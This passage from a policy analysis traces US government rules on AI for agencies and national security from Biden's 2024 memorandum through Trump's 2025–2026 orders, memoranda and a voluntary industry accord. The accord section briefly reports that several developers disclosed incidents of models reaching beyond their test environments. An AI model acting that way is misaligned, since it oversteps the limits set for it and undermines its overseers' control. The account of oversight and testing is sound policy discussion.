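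His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, took a similar position on forecasts. In a speech at the National Defense University, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024), he described some experts who expected AI to keep improving exponentially and others who thought it had stalled or soon would. He said he had to prepare for "the entire spectrum of possibilities". This is a reasonable argument for testing, since the harm from misjudging a weapon would far outweigh the effort involved, but it doesn't help in deciding how to divide a small staff between weapons and bias.

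The institute could test models only with the companies' consent. If it found that a model could seriously harm public safety, it could tell the developer and recommend changes, but Biden gave it no power to stop a release. When a reporter asked about making such commitments compulsory, an official said that talks with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum covered the government's own conduct. People worried about catastrophe also got less than they wanted. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) welcomed the memorandum but called for a move to "compulsory requirements for safe AI".

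Biden left office 88 days after issuing the memorandum, before any of its testing deadlines. CSIS had warned before the election that a new president would be in office by the time those deadlines arrived. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* reported that Trump later rescinded and replaced the memorandum.

### Prohibited and high-impact uses

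A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set the rules for agencies' own conduct. CSIS observes that the memorandum mostly leaves out the kinds of AI that spread between 2012 and 2022, such as face recognition, whereas the framework applies to all AI. This matters for present harms because many known cases of wrongful arrest and intrusive surveillance involve the older technology.

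National security agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

- profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of legal rights such as free speech
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex, disability or religion
- detect people's emotions, except for "a lawful and justified reason"
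- infer traits such as religion, race, sexual orientation or political identity from biometrics alone
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI without warning the reader
- remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

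Most of these bans have qualifications. An agency breaks the rules if it tracks a protester only because of her speech, but it may be complying if it can name any other reason. The bans on suppressing speech and on disadvantaging people because of race cover only conduct that was already illegal. Only the bans on final immigration decisions and on nuclear weapons have no qualifications.

Other uses were "high-impact" and required safeguards. The definition covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, human rights, civil rights, privacy, safety or certain other interests. Agencies had to presume that it included:

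- identifying or tracking people in real time by biometrics alone, for military or police action
- classifying someone as a terrorist or other threat, where this could affect their liberty, job or right to enter the country
- determining immigration status, where AI could influence the decision but not make it
- designing or managing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that someone might turn into a weapon by accident
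- running malicious software that rewrites its own code without human oversight and might spread or damage infrastructure
- using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence analysis

That list reflects concerns about both present harms and existential risk. Civil-rights groups have long complained about watch lists and immigration decisions, and self-spreading malware could do great damage without anyone intending it.

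OMB's lists of rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses also counted, but only for uses that took place in the United States, affected "U.S. persons" (roughly, citizens and permanent residents) or related to immigration. A foreigner abroad would have to rely on the general definition. Autonomous weapons stayed under an existing Defense Department directive. At the press call, a reporter pointed out that the armed forces were already using AI to help choose targets in the Middle East, and asked whether the United States would consider a ban on autonomous lethal weapons. Officials cited the directive, the new framework and the declaration on military AI that Harris had promoted, but did not say whether they would consider a ban.

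### What carried over from the OMB memorandum

Biden had asked for the framework to be as consistent as possible with OMB's rules. It kept the duties to assess and test a system almost intact but left out most of the provisions that an affected person could use.

| Subject | OMB memorandum | National security framework |
|---|---|---|
| Outright bans | None; OMB declined to ban emotion recognition | Nine, most of them qualified |
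| Impact assessment and realistic tests | Required | Required |
| Independent review | Required | "To the extent practicable" |
| Looking for discrimination | Required for rights-impacting AI | Required for all high-impact AI, with comparisons between groups "if applicable" |
| Repeat reviews | At least once a year | "At appropriate intervals" |
| Notice of a decision against someone | Required for rights-impacting AI | Federal personnel and people with job offers only |
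| Appeal to a human | Where practicable | Federal personnel and people with job offers only, where practicable |
| Consulting the people affected | Required for rights-impacting AI | Federal workforce, "as appropriate" |
| List of AI uses | Public | Sent to the national security adviser |

An agency that uses AI to help decide whether a traveller is a security threat must test the system in a realistic setting, train the staff who use it, and look for causes of harmful bias, such as more false alarms for one ethnic group. If the system wrongly flags a traveller, the framework does not require the agency to tell her that it used AI or to let her appeal. The benefit claimant whom a fraud model wrongly flagged would have had a right to notice under OMB's rules, and to a human review where practicable. An agency employee who was denied access to classified information with the help of AI would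 also have been entitled to notice, subject to other laws.

There are good reasons for some of this difference. Telling a suspected spy that an algorithm has flagged him would defeat the purpose of flagging him. But OMB had let agencies delay notice during a criminal investigation, and officials could have written a similar exception for intelligence work instead of leaving out notice to the public altogether.

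Under both documents, an agency's chief AI officer could grant waivers. The framework kept OMB's two grounds for a waiver and added a third, exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not waive any of the nine bans.

In some respects the national security waivers were more tightly controlled than OMB's. They expired after a year, though the officer could renew them, whereas OMB had refused to set an expiry date. The officer had to consult civil-liberties and privacy staff or other relevant officials before granting a waiver, and report it to the national security adviser within three days. But the public would learn much less, because the framework provided only for an annual count of waivers granted and still active, while OMB's rules provided for public summaries.

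Agencies' privacy and civil-liberties officers were to include details of each waiver in their annual reports. A 2007 law already requires those reports to go to Congress and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Outsiders with the right clearances might therefore see more than the public, if the officers wrote candidly.

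### What civil-liberties groups had asked for

The argument over the exemption began soon after the executive order. Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* objected to a "two-tiered approach" that would apply weaker rules to some of the systems with the gravest effects on people in the United States. Its examples included the secret algorithms that the Department of Homeland Security used to pick out travellers for closer checks, and a $3.4 million contract to score social media accounts for "pro-terrorist" sympathies. As far as the writers knew, nobody had tested the department's programmes of this kind for bias.

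When Young signed the OMB memorandum in March 2024, the ACLU complained that it "entirely or largely exempts" national security systems and intelligence agencies. In July, 12 organisations and three experts sent Sullivan and Reed, who were in charge of drafting the National Security Memorandum, a letter, which the Brennan Center (2024) published. The signatories included the ACLU, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Data & Society and UnidosUS. Several of these groups had campaigned for binding rules the previous summer.

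The groups wanted officials to use the OMB memorandum as the baseline. They said agencies should disclose which systems the new rules covered, report regularly to Congress and the oversight board, and grant waivers only when strictly necessary and for a limited time. They also wanted the government to ban or heavily restrict mass surveillance, emotion recognition, predictive policing, social media monitoring, and the use of AI to select military targets. They warned against letting the national security agencies grade their "own homework".

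Officials partly met some of these demands. They restricted emotion recognition, put a time limit on waivers and copied most of OMB's rules on testing. They classed predictive policing and social media monitoring as high-impact when those uses met the conditions for OMB's list, and required safeguards for them but did not ban them. The groups made the least progress on outside oversight and public disclosure.

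### How critics and supporters judged the result

Patrick Toomey, who led the ACLU's work on AI and national security, told Just Security that the policy left "glaring gaps" in independent oversight, transparency, notice and redress. In ABC News' *New rules for US national security agencies balance AI's promise*, the ACLU objected that the policy would let agencies "police themselves". Miller (2024) reports in *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* that the Center for Democracy and Technology made the same criticism.

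Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center was more positive about the safeguards, which she thought broadly resembled OMB's. She welcomed the requirement to check the quality of a system's data. But she expected the work to happen "almost entirely behind closed doors", and pointed out that the public could not tell which programmes came under which set of rules. She also doubted that internal watchdogs would be strong enough, because she said such offices at the Department of Homeland Security had consistently failed to stop racial and religious profiling.

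Venkatasubramanian said the new memorandum "kind of, maybe" placed meaningful limits on these agencies. He preferred the framework, partly because officials could update it without rewriting the memorandum, and he credited the administration with going further than it had to. That flexibility would also let a later administration weaken the framework easily.

Former White House lawyer Ashley Deeks called the use of AI in secret operations a "double black box", because outsiders can see neither how the algorithm works nor what the agency does with it. She noted that the memorandum did not require reports to Congress. The framework's waiver reports partly address that objection, but they would not show Congress how well a system worked when its operators followed every rule.

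Justin Hendrix counted 22 uses of "human rights" and 16 of "civil rights" by Biden, but thought the real purpose was to build AI into military, intelligence and police work. Word counts are poor evidence of priorities in either direction. The table of tests is better evidence, and it supports Hendrix only in part, because the framework did require agencies to look for discrimination.

Some experts worried instead that the rules could be too strict. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that China would not respect American limits, so officials should keep checking that the bans and high-impact categories did not overly restrict useful work.

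### The argument that rules speed adoption

Officials defended the restrictions as a way to make agencies use AI sooner. "Uncertainty breeds caution," Sullivan told military and intelligence professionals. He compared the framework to early railway safety standards, which he said had let trains run faster. On the press call, an official said agencies experiment less when they haven't been told what law and policy allow. CSIS adds a plausible reason, that civil servants avoid new tools when they fear breaking rules they don't know about.

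This argument works well for a clear ban or a standard test. An analyst can start work once she knows that AI may help with an immigration case but not decide it. It is much weaker for notice, appeals and outside inspection, which take time and may expose mistakes. Sullivan said that AI systems should be free of bias and discrimination, and argued that people would not trust American systems otherwise. But a traveller who never learns that AI flagged her has no reason to lose trust in it, so an agency interested only in adoption has little incentive to tell her.

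### Whether the exemption was the largest concession

The national security exemption was probably the largest concession on rights among Biden's choices about the government's own AI. The coalition letters of August and September 2023 had asked for no such exemption, and Biden could have refused it without new legislation. It covered decisions about surveillance, watch lists and military force, in which an error can deprive someone of liberty or life, and the people affected were the least likely to find out.

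The concession was larger in 2023 than at the end of 2024. For a year after the executive order, national security systems had no counterpart to OMB's rules and were covered only by existing law and the agencies' own principles. The framework then restored most of the testing but not the public's rights to notice and appeal. It also left unclear which systems counted as national security systems. DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes comments from experts who thought the term was too broad and might lead agencies to apply the rules inconsistently.

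The omission of federal grants may have affected more people, because it left out most decisions about public benefits. Biden could have tried attaching conditions to those grants, as he had for DNA screening. The lack of new duties on private lenders and employers affected even more people, but he had much less power to impose such duties without Congress.

Nothing in Sullivan's speech or the press call suggests that officials gave up rights protections in exchange for work on bioweapons or loss of control. Officials wanted to protect secrets and to put AI to use before China did. Letting everyone on a watch list appeal would have slowed adoption, whatever officials believed about the chance of extinction.

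## 2025 and 2026: which provisions survived the change of president

Biden had put tests of AI models for weapons risks and protections against discrimination in the same executive order, so Donald Trump ended both when he revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Over the next two years, his administration restored some of the work on severe risks, mostly in voluntary form, and removed most of the language on discrimination.

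That difference is some evidence that Biden had not connected the two concerns very firmly. The evidence is imperfect because which policies survive a change of president mainly depends on what the new government likes, and it may like only one of two policies that belong together.

### The revocation and the order that replaced it

The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal of Biden's order, which it accused of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The first complaint applied mostly to the duties on developers and the second to the sections on equity.

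Revoking the order ended the mandatory reports on large models and the instructions to coordinate civil-rights enforcement. By then, agencies had finished many of the order's other tasks. According to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, the White House said agencies had completed 69 of the tasks due within 180 days, and researchers could confirm 49 of these.

Trump's replacement order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). It mentions neither weapons nor discrimination. Trump wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but by "bias" he meant political slant, not unequal treatment. In July 2025 he signed another order to keep federal agencies from using models with such a slant, as the White House later noted.

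The January order also directed agencies to grant "all available exemptions" under Biden-era rules while they were rewriting those rules. Agencies could therefore use the OMB memorandum's waivers much more freely.

### New rules for agencies

Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise the memorandum. In April 2025 his budget director, Russell Vought, replaced it with Memorandum M-25-21, which kept more of Young's system than Trump's criticism of Biden might suggest.

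Vought merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, "high-impact AI". He kept Young's "principal basis" test for deciding which systems counted. Agencies still had to test these systems, write impact assessments, monitor performance, train staff and provide human oversight. They had a year to bring each system into compliance or stop using it. Chief AI officers could still grant waivers.

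Vought made the biggest cuts to the extra protections for rights. He dropped the separate duties to look for and reduce discrimination, to notify people when AI led to a decision against them, and to let them opt out. The benefit claimant whom a fraud model wrongly flagged, for example, could still ask for a human review where appropriate, but the agency no longer had a specific duty to check whether the model flagged her ethnic group more often, or to tell her that it had used AI.

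The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Department of Labor went further and withdrew guidance on discrimination by AI, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Executive Order Tracker*. In April 2025 Trump also told agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, a category that covers most algorithmic discrimination. These cases concern practices that harm one group without good reason, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

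In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, singling out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. The law firm briefing *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, from Lathrop GPM, treats his later order on advanced models as building on this one.

Action against some present harms kept its political support. In May 2025, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. Harris had described a similar case in London. Trump's March 2026 proposals for national AI legislation included protecting children. The harms that lost federal attention were mainly those involving race, sex and unequal treatment.

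### The AI Safety Institute's new name

In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to the institute's outside partners and had asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He wanted it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

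These were largely the risks the institute had been testing for under Biden. It lost its remit on discrimination, but it had published no test results on that subject, so its daily work probably changed little despite the new name.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 followed the same pattern. It recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's risk framework. It also called for the renamed center to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, and for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Biden had put nearly the same condition on research money in 2023.

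### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed his first executive order aimed specifically at the dangers of the most advanced models almost 17 months into his term. He had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May 2026, with technology executives present, but cancelled the event. He explained that the United States was leading China and that he didn't "want to do anything that's going to get in the way", Newsday reported. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the draft had asked companies for 90 days of access to new models before release, and the final order asked for about a month.

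The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
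3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
5. The two sides may then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early and repair their own weaknesses.

The 30 days come before release to those partners. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes them as coming before release to the public, which may not be the case. Trump also ruled out interpreting the section as authority to require licences or approval before release.

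This is much narrower than Biden's compulsory reporting rule, which also covered biological weapons and self-replication. Its threshold is better designed, because it depends on what a model can do rather than on the computing power used to train it, and so could cover a small model with dangerous abilities. But developers can decline to take part, and the threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot judge it. The administration finished the framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

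The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation objected, accurately, that the order has "no mention of civil rights, algorithmic discrimination, or equity". It conceded that the order might do real good, because cyberattacks on hospitals and banks also hurt Black patients and customers, but it criticized Trump for leaving out civil rights while also removing earlier safeguards. It cited a NIST study in which many facial-recognition algorithms wrongly matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

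Leaving hiring and lending out of an order on cybersecurity would be reasonable if the administration were addressing discrimination elsewhere, but it had instead withdrawn guidance on the subject. The foundation overstated its case, however, when it said these harms had no federal check. The civil-rights statutes remain in force, and people can still sue under them, though with less help from agencies.

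### The National Security Memorandum

Biden's National Security Memorandum outlasted his executive order by more than 16 months. Trump rescinded the memorandum and its "associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The administration said it did so because Biden's memorandum had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single suppliers.

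Provisions on both present harms and existential risk were dropped. The nine prohibited uses and the list of high-impact uses are gone, and so are Biden's instructions to test models for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers. The new memorandum mentions none of these weapons. It moves much of the testing work to the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) and the intelligence agencies, which had 120 days to submit standard methods.

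Trump did require AI systems to be "steerable" and "controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A researcher worried about loss of control would also want this, but Trump's immediate concern was control by companies. He told agencies to make sure that no supplier could disable or substantially change a system without the government's approval.

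That clause followed a dispute with Anthropic, which Nguyen and Horowitz describe in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. Anthropic's contract had for a time contained limits that civil-liberties groups had failed to get from Biden.

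The new memorandum prohibits using AI to censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance, and includes a promise to respect civil liberties. EPIC, a privacy group, objected that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to do this and refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although many non-citizens in the United States have the same constitutional protections. Officials had until early September to write a new governance policy as consistent as possible with OMB's 2025 rules, which had dropped the separate duty to look for discrimination.

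### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a two-page agreement on advanced AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment (whether a model does what its makers intend), including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They also agreed that their models should not break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee would check the controls.

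Four of the six had also signed the commitments of July 2023. Those commitments included research and reporting on bias, which is not among the risks in Mascellino's account of the new agreement. The new agreement does more for people worried about loss of control, since it covers models that act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

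Like Biden's commitments, the accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) criticised it for letting the companies define the scope of their own oversight. On the day of the signing Trump also ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that he uses the new term for AI in general, so the change is not evidence that he accepts theories about machines far beyond human ability.

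Five days later he put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". The task force would consult consumers and public interest groups as well as companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This might let civil-rights groups give their views, but it created no rule.

By October 2026, the main provisions stood as follows:

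| Biden's provision | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Compulsory reports on the largest models | Ended in January 2025; voluntary access from 2026, based on cyber abilities |
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed, and kept for testing national security risks |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Backed again in the 2025 Action Plan |
| Testing and human review of agencies' most consequential AI | Kept, and still binding on agencies |
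| Duty on agencies to look for discrimination and give notice | Dropped as a separate requirement |
| Guidance on AI and job discrimination | Withdrawn |
| National security bans, safeguards and weapons tests | Rescinded in June 2026 |

Provisions on severe risks did not fare better in every respect, because the government's arrangements with developers of the most dangerous models are voluntary, while agencies must follow its rules for their own high-impact AI.

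### How former officials and critics judged it

Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, told Ezra Klein of the New York Times in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable systems would probably arrive during Trump's presidency. If he was right, the Trump administration would have to return to AI safety whatever it thought of Biden. Buchanan also defended the AI Safety Institute's work with companies as voluntary and did not accept that safety had to slow the technology down.

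Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the AI Bill of Rights, argued in *The mirage of AI deregulation* (Science, 2026) that the Trump administration was still intervening heavily in AI by other means. On that view, rights protections disappeared even though the government was still governing AI.

Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, saw "more continuity than change" in what Trump's memorandum meant for national security agencies. He pointed to the principle that commanders remain responsible for how their forces use AI, but doubted whether people would trust Trump's White House to apply it. His judgement is fair for military command but much less so for travellers on a watch list, because the framework's requirement to look for causes of harmful bias had gone.

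Republican critics thought Biden had tried to do too much. His supporters might accept a practical version of this argument, that putting equity and weapons in one order gave opponents of the equity provisions a reason to revoke the weapons provisions as well. The National Security Memorandum, a separate document, did last longer, but it also contained civil rights protections. And Trump's refusal to allow compulsory licensing in 2026 suggests that he would have ended the compulsory reports even if Biden had issued them alone.

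People with different priorities concluded that Congress should put AI safeguards into law. Vinh Nguyen, who had been the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, wanted lawmakers to codify the new memorandum's main safeguards. In December 2025, Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced an AI Civil Rights Act that would ban systems with a disparate impact in important areas of life and require testing before and after use.

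### Why severe risks came back and discrimination did not

One explanation is that policies on catastrophic risk lasted because they fit national security. Before Trump took office, the Institute for Law & AI observed that administrations tend to keep much of their predecessors' national security policy. Lutnick kept the AI Safety Institute's work on cyberattacks and weapons a year before the June 2026 order. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* finds that the administration governs AI mainly through security, infrastructure and procurement.

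But national security can also be an argument for doing less. Trump cancelled the May signing because he wanted to protect America's lead over China. On his first day back in office, he had also ended Biden's compulsory reports, although they were based on a defence law.

The other explanation is that models had become more capable. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) links the June order to the vulnerabilities that models such as Anthropic's Mythos were revealing. This fits the timing and explains why the order covers cyberattacks but not biological weapons, since the models' cyber abilities had just alarmed officials. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) likewise describes a move away from the free hand that Trump had first given developers.

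NOTUS reports that officials spent several weeks weighing the need to prepare for disruption against their wish to regulate lightly. Its account of that debate does not mention discrimination.

Security concerns better explain which risks the Trump administration continued to address, and AI's growing capability better explains when it acted on them. Neither fully explains its treatment of discrimination. Agencies were also using AI more widely, which gave biased systems more chances to do harm, but the administration did not restore the Biden-era protections. It had rejected them as "ideological", and better evidence of harm was unlikely to overcome that objection.
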